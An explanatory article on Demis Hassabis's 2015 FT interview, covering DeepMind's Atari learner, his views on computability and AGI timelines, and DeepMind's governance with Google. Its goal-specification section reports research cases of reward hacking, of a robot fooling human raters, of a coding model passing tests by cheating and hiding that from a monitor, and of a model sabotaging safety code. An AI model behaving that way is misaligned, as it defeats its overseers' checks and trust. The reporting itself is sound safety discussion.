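# Demis Hassabis's "Lunch with the FT": what he said about general AI, Google and safety, and what followed

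## What was the interview, and what did Hassabis say he was building?

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He ran DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). The Financial Times published its *Lunch with the FT* interview with him on 30 January 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind. Murad Ahmed, then the newspaper's European technology correspondent, wrote it.

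The two men met at Hakkasan Hanway Place, a basement Cantonese restaurant in central London where Hassabis had taken Google executives during the meetings that led to the sale. Before they ordered, Ahmed asked whether Hassabis's work would lead to human extinction. Hassabis thought the worry premature, and over lunch they went on to discuss chess, Google and the brain. Ahmed's article mixes quotation with paraphrase and his own explanations, and some of the boldest sentences about minds and machines are Ahmed's own.

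The title "Demis Hassabis, master of the new machine age" and the date March 2016 are not those of this interview. They appear to come from a later Financial Times profile, from around the time DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol.

### From chess to DeepMind

Hassabis traced his interest in intelligence to chess. He trained from the age of four and was a master by 13. He told Ahmed that a thoughtful child who spends those years playing adults and grandmasters can't help wondering how the brain comes up with a move. At eight he spent tournament winnings on a Spectrum home computer and started programming. As a teenager he helped design the amusement park video game *Theme Park*, and in 1998 he founded a games company, Elixir Studios, partly to learn how to run a business.

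In 2005 he went back to university for a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. He studied the hippocampus, a brain region that people need for navigating, recalling the past and imagining the future. The journal *Science* put his work connecting memory with imagination among its ten breakthroughs of 2007, according to *Demis Hassabis*, a biography from CBMM, an MIT research centre. Hassabis presented all this to Ahmed as preparation. He said he had decided on something like DeepMind while at Cambridge in the 1990s and had known then that it was a 20-year plan.

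By January 2015 DeepMind had about 100 employees, most with at least one PhD, and Google had bought it for a reported £400m. Hassabis called the company an "Apollo programme" for AI.

Its aim was to build what Ahmed calls "general" AI: systems that take in unstructured information from their surroundings and use it to make their own decisions and predictions. This is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small set of tasks. Hassabis had explained the difference to the BBC in 2014 using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He said in the BBC's *Demis Hassabis* that Deep Blue played superb chess because people had programmed it to, but that it could not play noughts and crosses.

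Ahmed's own account of narrow AI is a little different, and it muddles the point. Hassabis disliked the teaching at Cambridge, and he complained audibly in one lecture and walked out after the lecturer rebuked him. In describing that teaching, Ahmed explains narrow AI as the kind that needs programmers to label its data. But a system can learn without labels and still do only one thing, and DeepMind's best-known system in 2015 fits that description rather well.

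DeepMind's founders wrote more about machines that learn than about completed human-level AI. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, a short essay for the website Edge, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) denied that human-level AI was imminent and expected the work to draw on both machine learning and neuroscience. At the lunch, the evidence that DeepMind was progressing towards human-level AI was a program that played old video games.

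### How the Atari system learned

The program was the deep Q-network, or DQN. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. The games came from the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980, and the reward was the change in the game's score. DQN received the pixels on the screen, the score, the list of possible joystick actions and a signal when the game ended. DeepMind did not program in what a paddle, a ball or a missile was.

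The "Q" is the total future reward a player can expect from taking a given action in a given situation on the screen and then playing as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma). With γ = 0.9, a point ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point now. A player that knew the true Q for every action would only have to pick the action with the highest Q.

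Nobody knows the true values at the start, so the program has to improve its guesses. It can do this because the values on successive screens have to agree with each other: an action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted worth of the best action on the next screen. When the two sides disagree, the program moves its old guess part of the way towards the new evidence. The rule, called the Q-learning update, is

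Q ← Q + α[r + γ max Q′ − Q]

Here r is the reward just received, max Q′ is the highest Q among the actions available on the next screen, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets how much of the error each update corrects. Suppose the program values an action at Q = 10. It takes the action, receives r = 5, and reaches a screen where max Q′ = 20. With γ = 0.9, this result implies a value of 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23, so the old estimate was 13 too low. With α = 0.1, the program corrects a tenth of that error, raising Q by 1.3 to 11.3.

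After many such corrections, value spreads backwards from the moments when the score goes up to the moves that led to them. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the paper that introduced DQN, showed this in the submarine game Seaquest. The predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the program's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone.

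DQN used a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, to estimate Q from the picture. A table with one Q for every possible screen would have been impossibly large and no help with a screen the program had never seen. The researchers turned each frame grey, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and fed in the last four frames together, since a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The network produced one number for each possible action, of which there were 4 to 18 depending on the game. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the square of the bracketed error in the update rule.

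At first the program chose all its moves at random. Over the first million frames the share of random moves fell to one in ten, and it stayed there for the rest of the ten million frames of training so that the program kept trying different moves. The researchers also counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, whatever its size, so that they could use the same settings for games with very different scoring. The reward of 5 in the example above would have counted as 1. This meant that DQN could not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

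Combining Q-learning with neural networks had a bad reputation because the estimates could spiral out of control. Successive frames are nearly identical, and a program that learns from its latest moves can end up training on little besides their results. Mnih and colleagues addressed this with experience replay. The program stored its most recent million frames and learned from small random samples, 32 at a time. When the team switched replay off, performance fell severely. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, compared the method to the way the hippocampus, Hassabis's old subject, rapidly reactivates recent experiences during rest and sleep. The 2015 version of DQN also computed its targets from a frozen copy of the network, which the program refreshed only occasionally. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, this kept the target from shifting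 with every correction.

The 2013 paper covered seven games. DQN beat an expert human player at three of them, Breakout, Enduro and Pong. The human figures are median scores after about two hours' practice at each game, and the DQN figures are averages. The last column puts DQN on a scale where random play is 0% and the human is 100%. DeepMind adopted this formula in 2015, but it also works on the 2013 scores.

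| Game | Random play | Human expert | DQN, 2013 | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

Results vary widely between the games. Mnih and colleagues attributed the three lowest to the need for strategies that work only over a long stretch of play. They also reported that DQN beat all earlier programs on six of the seven games. That number has caused some confusion. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, lists six games at human level, but the paper lists three.

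Ahmed had watched a video of Hassabis presenting the system and wrote that the machine ends up solving problems "faster and better than any human". That was true for some games, but in Space Invaders, the game Ahmed describes, the 2013 score was far below the human expert's. The video may have shown a better version.

Better results arrived within a month of the lunch. In February 2015 DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* that tested DQN on 49 games, with the same design and settings for all of them. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the games and passed 75% of a professional games tester's level on more than half. On many of the others, it was still below that mark. In Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, DQN learned without being taught to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball bounced around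 behind the wall and cleared the bricks from the back.

Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN a "general purpose learning agent". It was general in how it learned, since one method worked on dozens of games without anyone adjusting it, which Deep Blue's programmers could not have claimed. But *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well, so DeepMind had to train afresh for each game. A single system that carries what it knows from one task to the next was still to come, and Hassabis did not claim otherwise over lunch.

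### The claim about the brain

His confidence that someone could take that step rested partly on his view of the brain. He allowed that humans might be unique in some ways, but thought it unlikely that intelligence was one of them. "With the brain, there isn't anything non-computable," he said.

A function is "computable" if some finite step-by-step procedure gives the right output for every input. Alan Turing made the idea precise in 1936 with the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that never runs out of time or memory. Even this machine cannot solve some well-defined problems. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Hassabis claims that human intelligence never depends on the brain doing something a Turing machine could not.

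Ahmed then goes further than Hassabis's quoted words, writing that the brain is a computer like any other, that people can therefore recreate it, and that imagination, creativity and "even consciousness" may be the equivalent of software. Hassabis was talking about intelligence, and when consciousness came up again he said only that DeepMind's research programme contained no item for programming it. Computability would not settle whether a program could be conscious, because it concerns which outputs follow from which inputs. A program could match a person on all of those, and it would still be an open question whether the program had any experiences.

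Even for intelligence, the claim isn't enough to show that people could build AGI. If the claim is right, some program could do what the brain does, but people would still have to find that program and run it in a reasonable time on a machine they could build. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review Hassabis wrote with colleagues, starts from the premise that the space of possible designs is vast and that very few of them would work. It therefore argues for studying the brain, the only existing proof that such an intelligence is possible.

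Three years before the lunch, Hassabis and the roboticist Rodney Brooks took opposite sides in *Nature* on whether the brain is a useful guide to building intelligent machines. Hassabis wrote "Model the brain's algorithms", and Brooks wrote "Avoid the cerebral blind alley". Brooks argued that scientists had come to describe the brain as a digital computer, that this picture leaves out much of the brain's complexity, and that building intelligent machines from it is circular. His argument does not show that anything in the brain is non-computable. It does suggest that researchers may be wrong about what the brain computes, in which case knowing that it is computable would not help them much.

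The more serious objection is that a computable problem can still take longer than the age of the universe to solve. James Manyika, a senior Google executive and so a friendly questioner, raised a version of this in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Hassabis in the journal *Daedalus*. He asked whether the halting problem and P versus NP limit how far a computational view of the world can go. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

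Hassabis agreed that there are limits, and said he suspects that P and NP differ. But he thinks learning gets around more of the difficulty than people expected. An average protein could fold into roughly 10^300 shapes, and the game of Go has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many to try them all. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from about 150,000 known structures which shapes are plausible and searched only among those. AlphaGo did much the same with moves. Most of the computing happens during training, which produces a compact model that can find a good approximate answer quickly.

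This seems largely right as a reply to the worry about P versus NP. That question is about exact solutions in the worst case. People don't find those either, so a machine could be as intelligent as a person without them.

In 2015 Hassabis told Ahmed that a computer could in principle do whatever the brain does. Elsewhere in the 2026 conversation, he adds that the brain, which he calls a biological approximation to a Turing machine, could in theory learn anything computable. This is why he treats the brain as the standard of generality. He also says that "maybe" most natural systems will turn out to be things an ordinary computer can simulate or learn. Intuition, he says, "is not magic", and an AI system could in the limit model it. This brings him close to Ahmed's gloss on creativity, but he still lists consciousness among the big questions that drew him to science as a child.

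In *Daedalus*, Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said at the time that no existing system could do this.

The examples of Go and proteins don't show how much of human thinking is like them. Hassabis told Manyika that DeepMind looks for problems with a huge space of possibilities, plenty of data or a good simulator, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Atari games fit perfectly because the score is shown on the screen, but nobody has defined a score for much of what people do.

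## What did he say about the dangers, and how have his forecasts held up?

Hassabis answered the question about extinction by talking about timing. He told the Financial Times that dangerous AI was "very, very far in the future" compared with what DeepMind was doing, "which is playing Pong on Atari", and called the fears at the time "science fiction stories". He thought the next "four, five, 10 years" would bring a lot more information about what these systems do, what they compute and "how to specify the right goals". He did not rule out that AI could kill everyone. He said it would be hugely powerful, and that this was why he worked on it.

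Hassabis set a deadline only for his forecast about learning, and those ten years ended in January 2025. As the lunch ended, Murad Ahmed asked him how long general AI would take. Hassabis gave no date, and talked instead about systems that reconfigure themselves in ways nobody had programmed and about how the conversation was changing the synapses in both men's brains.

The danger must have looked remote when DeepMind's Atari program was still failing at Pong. In a conversation at Stanford in May 2026, which McDowell (2026) published with a transcript, Hassabis recalled that the program went months without winning a point. It jerked the bat around and lost 21–0 while DeepMind's money ran down, and he wondered whether the company had started 10 or 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, possibly by luck, and after that it began to win whole games.

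### What he said elsewhere at the time

Hassabis said more about the dangers elsewhere. 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* quotes him telling *MIT Technology Review* in 2014 that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, "but we are on the first rungs of the ladder". The founders' essay for Edge, from the same month as the lunch, complained about Hollywood's doomsday images, but Hassabis and his colleagues also called safety and ethics a topic that everyone should be thinking about very seriously. They expected human-level AI to take "a generation of talented researchers", and saw this as an advantage because it would give the field time to work on safety questions.

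In September 2015 Hassabis told the BBC's Kamal Ahmed, in *Google's Demis Hassabis*, that concerns about AI were "valid". He wanted people to debate them "now, decades before" AI had any power worth worrying about, so that the answers would be ready well in advance. He thought *The Terminator* was extremely unrealistic, but he did worry about "unintended things - something you might have missed".

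These positions are consistent, because someone can believe that a danger is decades away and still want people to start on it now if the work is likely to take decades. At lunch Hassabis dismissed the idea of a robot army. He took seriously the chance that well-meaning engineers would overlook something, but a reader who saw only the lunch interview would not have learned this. He told Ahmed of the *Financial Times* that people were getting ahead of themselves. When he said they should start early, he was talking to Ahmed of the BBC.

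### AlphaGo and the date of AGI

Fourteen months after the lunch, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. It had learned from human games and then from playing itself. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) says the win came a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible. DeepMind had been telling people that the match was 50-50.

On the morning after the first game, he gave Byford of The Verge an interview, published at length as *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*. They discussed phones, hospitals, video games and household robots, but not danger, even when Byford asked about the far future and mentioned the "wild sci-fi places" people's minds go to. Hassabis said he was looking forward to AI research assistants.

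Hassabis forecast that phone assistants would improve subtly within two or three years, and that a "big step change" was perhaps "four to five, five-plus years away". OpenAI released ChatGPT six years and eight months later, in November 2022, which fits "five-plus" on a generous reading. But he hadn't expected a system to learn so much from internet text without acting in a real or simulated world. At Stanford he said that "probably the only surprise" to him on the science in 15 years was how well transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots, had worked for language.

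After ChatGPT came out, his timelines for AGI became shorter and more definite. In May 2023 he thought human-level AI might be only a few years off (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). In 2025 he talked about AGI helping people to colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030", which Wilkins called an extraordinary claim (2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). At Stanford in May 2026 he put AGI at about 2030, give or take a year. That same week he said at a Google event that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of the era that AGI would bring.

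In July 2026, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". In August, he told staff in a note announcing his change of post that he felt it was "close at hand"; the note appears in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. By October, he was saying two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports this from a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which he also said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

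Two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029. The middle of that range is about a year earlier than 2030, the date he had given five months before, in May.

Nobody had built AGI by January 2025, and by Hassabis's own account nobody has built it yet, so his forecast at the lunch was right if he meant "not in the next ten years". But if his October estimate is right, AGI will arrive about 14 years after the lunch. A generation is usually 20 or 30 years, and "decades" means at least 20, so by that estimate his public forecasts of 2015 put AGI about six years too late, or more.

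Hassabis has since given a different account. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that in 2010 the founders had thought of DeepMind as a 20-year project, and that it was on track. A blog post from the time supports him. At the end of 2011 his co-founder, Shane Legg, wrote that he expected human-level AI in about 2028, close to the end of those 20 years, and that 2025 was the single most likely year.

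But the forecast was Legg's, and Legg also signed the Edge essay that used the word "generation". Hassabis told the Stanford audience that success "seemed very improbable" 15 or 20 years ago. The best reading seems to be that he planned for 20 years without thinking the plan would probably work. The record doesn't show that he privately expected AGI by 2030 when he told Ahmed it was very far off.

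His recent dates are still only forecasts, and he has spent his life trying to make them come true. Kanchwala notes that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, was already predicting AI better than almost all humans at almost everything in two to three years. Kanchwala adds that agreement on a number "doesn't prove it right". Outlets disagree about what Hassabis had said earlier in 2026, so the exact path of his estimates is uncertain, though their direction is clear.

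### The boxing program

Murad Ahmed illustrated the danger with a video of the Atari program playing a boxing game. After a few seconds of sparring, the program corners its opponent and pummels him into submission. The audience laughed when Hassabis explained that the program "ruthlessly exploits the weakness in the system it has found". Ahmed thought this might be an apt analogy for what AI could do to people, and then cited Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might be the last big event in human history.

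The program was learning to increase its reward, and wasn't ruthless in any ordinary sense. In Atari's *Boxing* a player scores as soon as a punch lands, and DQN's reward was the change in its lead over the opponent. Atari games suit this kind of learning because, as Hassabis told Byford, they give points often. In Go the only score comes at the end, so a player who has made a hundred moves can't easily tell which of them won the game. Suppose that the *Boxing* program, moving at random, traps its opponent in a corner. Its punches now land one after another because the opponent can't get away. The program learns to place a high value on punching there, and then on the moves that led to the corner, and before long it heads for the corner in every match. In the tests DeepMind published in February 2015, DQN won at *Boxing* by about 72 points on average, and the professional games tester won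 by about 4.

The boxing program did what the game's designers wanted, though perhaps not in the way they had pictured, because the point of boxing is to win and the score measures winning. AlphaGo's goal also matched what its makers wanted, since it looked for the move most likely to win. Problems arise when the score leaves out something the system's makers care about. Goal specification means stating a goal so that a system pursuing it produces the result its makers want, which is hard because people seldom know everything they have left out.

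Jack Clark and Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, described the best-known example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* in December 2016. They trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. People who play it try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets again and again as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course. The program scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

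A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing the line pays a bonus of 20 points, while circling pays 3 points every ten steps for as long as the program likes. With a discount factor γ = 0.99, circling is worth

3γ^10 + 3γ^20 + 3γ^30 + … = 3γ^10 / (1 − γ^10) ≈ 28

A program that has learned the values of circling and finishing will circle even when the finish is one step away. The designers could raise the bonus until finishing scores more than circling, but only if they know about the lagoon. A weak program might never find it. So the better a system is at getting a high score, the more likely it is to find ways to score that its makers didn't want.

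DeepMind had created a small mismatch of this kind by counting every gain in score as 1. DQN earned more reward for hitting two targets worth 10 points each than for hitting one worth 200, although the researchers judged the program by the game's real score.

None of these programs had any attitude to people. Ahmed wrote that it was uncertain whether intelligent machines would be "motivated by a desire to guide and assist us" or to get rid of people. The boat example suggests a different worry, close to the one Hassabis described to the BBC. A system could do great harm while pursuing a carelessly written goal.

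### What people have learned about specifying goals

The most important advance was to learn the score from human judgments instead of writing it by hand. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. A second neural network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions became the program's score. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula. Developers later used the same method to make chatbots helpful and polite.

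Training with human feedback has a weakness that the researchers found straight away. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the people giving feedback rewarded what they saw, and it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Human feedback avoids the need to express a goal in numbers, but the judges can be fooled, and this problem gets worse as systems take on work that people can't easily check.

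Google DeepMind published its own account of the problem, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in April 2025, three months after Hassabis's ten years were up. The paper treats misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, as one of the main risks of AGI, and lists faulty specification among its causes. The company's announcement gave the example of an AI that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken. The paper proposes two defences. Developers should train the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge its work. They should also monitor the model and limit its access, so that it does little damage if the training fails. By proposing the second defence, the company admits that it does not yet know how to specify the right goals, since it would have much less need for monitoring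 and limits if it did.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar finding in 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. A model in training on programming tasks had learned to make the tests pass without writing code that worked. They caught it by having another model read the first model's written reasoning, which often stated its plan. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

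Later that year a team at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began doing other bad things that no one had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research. The researchers largely prevented this other behavior by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but it no longer seemed to generalize from cheating to other bad behavior.

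Hassabis made a weaker and a stronger forecast, and only the weaker one came true. At lunch he promised only "a lot more information". Researchers in 2026 do know far more about how specified goals fail than anyone did in 2015, and they have methods that work well enough for products used by hundreds of millions of people. He told Kamal Ahmed, more ambitiously, that an understanding of how to build these goal systems, and of what values machines should have, would "come over the next decade", and that governments would then know what to regulate. But in his July 2026 essay Hassabis recommends testing the most advanced models for signs of deception and for attempts to get round their safeguards, and writes that progress is "outpacing our understanding of the technology". At Stanford he said that leading scientists would not agree even on a short list of the checks needed.

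### Was he right to wait for evidence?

There is a good case that he was. In 2015 no one knew what kind of system would become powerful. DeepMind was building programs that learned by acting in games, whereas the systems that worry Hassabis now began by learning from text, which he hadn't foreseen. Detailed rules for programs that played Atari games would have been useless for these systems. Much of the evidence about cheating also comes from experiments on models that didn't exist in 2015, and it has led to specific remedies that nobody could have worked out then.

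This is a better argument for delaying rules than for delaying research. The boat in the lagoon required little technology beyond what DeepMind already had, and someone looking for such failures in 2015 could have found them.

A second objection is that Hassabis knew of a danger that had little to do with how the systems worked. He told the Stanford audience that "about 15 years ago, 10 years ago", a period that includes the year of the lunch, he had been very worried that more and more companies would see how important AI was and race to build it. Racing companies have a reason to cut corners on safety because, as he put it, those that take more time lose ground to the others. He needed no experiments to see this and could have raised it when Ahmed asked about extinction, but the article doesn't mention it.

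He is still cautious about rules. In 2015 he told the BBC that it was "much too early to think about regulation". His July 2026 essay calls for urgent action and proposes an American standards body that would test the most advanced models, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of release. In October, according to Kanchwala, he said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". She finds this hard to reconcile with a report that he had warned a Dublin conference the week before of a serious security incident within about two years. The statements can be consistent, since his standards body would start with voluntary tests and revise them every few months. But the argument for waiting until people understand the technology is weaker coming from someone who expects AGI by 2029. In *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (Higgins, 2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about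 Google DeepMind, stressed the urgent need for regulation.

The evidence so far suggests that Hassabis was right about the machines of 2015 but too hopeful about what would happen in the years that followed. The Edge essay had relied on slow progress to give researchers time for the safety questions. In July 2026 he wrote that people could deal with the technical risks "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and that they were not yet doing so. He said at Stanford that if he could have waved a magic wand, scientists would have built AGI together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if that had delayed it by perhaps ten years.

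## Why did he sell to Google, and what became of the ethics board?

Hassabis never got the CERN-like project he wanted. He sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014, and over lunch a year later Ahmed asked why he had sold when the company had plenty of money and backers such as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk.

Hassabis told the Financial Times that he hadn't planned to sell. He had wanted to "build a Google ourselves", but came to think that building AI and a multibillion-dollar company at the same time was probably impossible, and he cared much more about the research. Larry Page, Google's chief executive, then pointed out that he himself had already spent 15 years building Google, with luck as well as skill, and asked why Hassabis didn't use its infrastructure and concentrate on the mission. Hassabis thought about it a lot and "didn't have a good argument against that".

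DeepMind's later costs suggest that he was right about the money. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reports that DeepMind initially raised £2m, including £1.4m from Thiel. In 2017 it spent £200m on staff alone and lost £282m. Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games, but his previous games company had closed in 2005 after several flops. Few start-ups could have afforded the computing power either. The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind described in January 2016 ran on up to 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

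Hassabis reportedly made about £80m from the sale. He told Ahmed that money was useful because it left him free to make the right choices for his goals, and Ahmed believed him.

### What he asked for in return

Hassabis said he had pushed for safeguards to keep DeepMind "semi-autonomous". It would stay in London, and it was setting up an ethics board to govern how people could use its technology. Among other things, the board would rule out military uses. He was interviewing philosophers and other experts for the board, but would not name them.

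Ahmed objected that Hassabis still had to report to Google's executives and would surely have kept better control of his creation by staying independent. Hassabis replied with reasons for selling that explain why he needed Google's resources but don't answer Ahmed's point. An owner can move an office or withdraw autonomy whenever it likes, so if anything was going to limit Google's control, it was the ethics board.

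People were already curious about the board. Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what DeepMind could be so worried about that it had insisted on having one.

Five years later, Hodson reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London drew it up. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever anyone might create it, and Google could not take over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. Hodson's source for all this was one anonymous person familiar with the deal, who thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. A second anonymous source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest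 days". Neither company has published the agreement's text.

If the description is accurate, the agreement was narrower than what Hassabis described at lunch. He told Ahmed that the board would govern DeepMind's technology in general, but the agreement covered only AGI. Hassabis thinks AGI does not exist yet, so on this reading the board has never had anything to control. It is also unclear who would decide that AGI had arrived.

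The agreement could also be hard to enforce. Google became DeepMind's only shareholder, and a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors. Directors chosen by Google could agree to change the contract or never enforce it against Google. The barristers may have foreseen this and given the founders a right to sue in their own names, but it is impossible to tell without the text.

### The meeting at SpaceX

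The board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, near Los Angeles. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) lists Musk, Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as attending. *Ego, Fear and Money*, a 2023 New York Times article by Cade Metz and colleagues, describes the discussion. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warned that the public would turn on Google as AI took people's jobs, and argued that the company would have to share its wealth. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt and Page thought the worry was overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

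Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, told Isaacson that Musk came away thinking the board was worthless, because the people from Google had no intention of accepting limits on their power. Teller is a named witness, but he worked for Musk, who was about to become Google's rival. In May 2015, three months before the meeting, Sam Altman had emailed Musk to suggest that someone other than Google should build AI first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In December 2015 Altman and Musk launched OpenAI as its co-chairs, and the announcement listed Hoffman among its donors.

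Two of the outsiders who advised DeepMind on safety were backing a competitor within four months. This was partly bad luck, but any such board would have had a similar problem. To judge DeepMind's work, its members had to understand AI and know what the company was planning. In 2015 few people outside Google both knew enough about AI and had enough power to stand up to Page, and some of them wanted to build it themselves.

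Sources disagree about whether the board ever met. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), which draws on the Guardian, dates its first meeting to early 2016. In 2021 a former DeepMind employee told Business Insider anonymously that it had never convened. The accounts of the SpaceX meeting are more detailed and come partly from named people, so that meeting very probably happened. The former employee may have meant that the board never did its job. That fits everything else known about it, and nobody has pointed to a decision it made.

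### Project Mario

After the meeting, DeepMind's founders spent years trying to win a structure that would put AGI beyond the control of Google's shareholders, an effort known as Project Mario. Its fullest history is in *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), which was publicized as having "unprecedented access". That access provides named witnesses, but it also means that much of the story comes from the founders' side, which lost. Business Insider's *Inside DeepMind's secret plot to break away from Google* (Langley and Coulter, 2021) relies mostly on anonymous current and former employees.

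In 2017, according to Langley and Coulter, DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to separate from Google. DeepMind would become a "global interest company", a name meant to show that its technology would affect the whole world. But no such legal form exists, so the founders still had to find a structure that a court would recognise.

They settled on a company limited by guarantee, a British form that many charities use. It has no shares, so nobody can buy control that way and there are no shareholders expecting a dividend. Its members each promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails, and they vote on who runs it. Under the proposal, Alphabet would keep paying DeepMind's bills and get an exclusive licence to its technology, provided it stayed within certain ethical limits. In 2019 DeepMind registered a new company, DeepMind Labs Limited,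 and a holding company. The filings are public, but the explanation that they were preparations for the split comes from two unnamed former employees.

This was a poor bargain for Alphabet, which would go on paying for everything and become a customer of a company it had already bought. Google told DeepMind that the idea made no sense given how much it had invested, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), which summarises Parmy Olson's reporting in the *Wall Street Journal*. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show that it lost £477m that year and that Alphabet wrote off £1.1bn of its debt.

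The founders had some bargaining power. Hodson points out that many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and that Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's triumphs also made Google look good, but each one made DeepMind more valuable to Google too. *Google DeepMind*, a 2023 message to staff from Sundar Pichai and Hassabis, describes Google as an "AI-first company since 2016", the year of AlphaGo's victory. By then the founders were asking Google to give up control of the technology on which it was staking its future. They also lost their main ally when Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019 and Pichai took over.

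### What outsiders could see

None of this was public at the time. In January 2017 the Guardian asked Google and DeepMind who sat on the ethics board and what it had discussed, but neither company would say.

That October DeepMind started a research unit called Ethics & Society. Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that it would help technologists put ethics into practice and help society direct the effects of AI. Its independent fellows, whose names DeepMind published, gave advice and guidance, but nothing in the announcement let them stop a project. As Silicon Republic reported, the unit was not the board that Google had promised. DeepMind could point to it when people asked about ethics, while the question of who would control AGI stayed confidential.

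DeepMind's health division had its own panel of outsiders, and what happened to the division shows how little independence "semi-autonomous" meant in practice. Suleyman ran the division, which made Streams, an app that warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. In 2016 he promised that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google absorbed the division. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that the hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that running Streams as a Google service did not mean using the data in other Google products.

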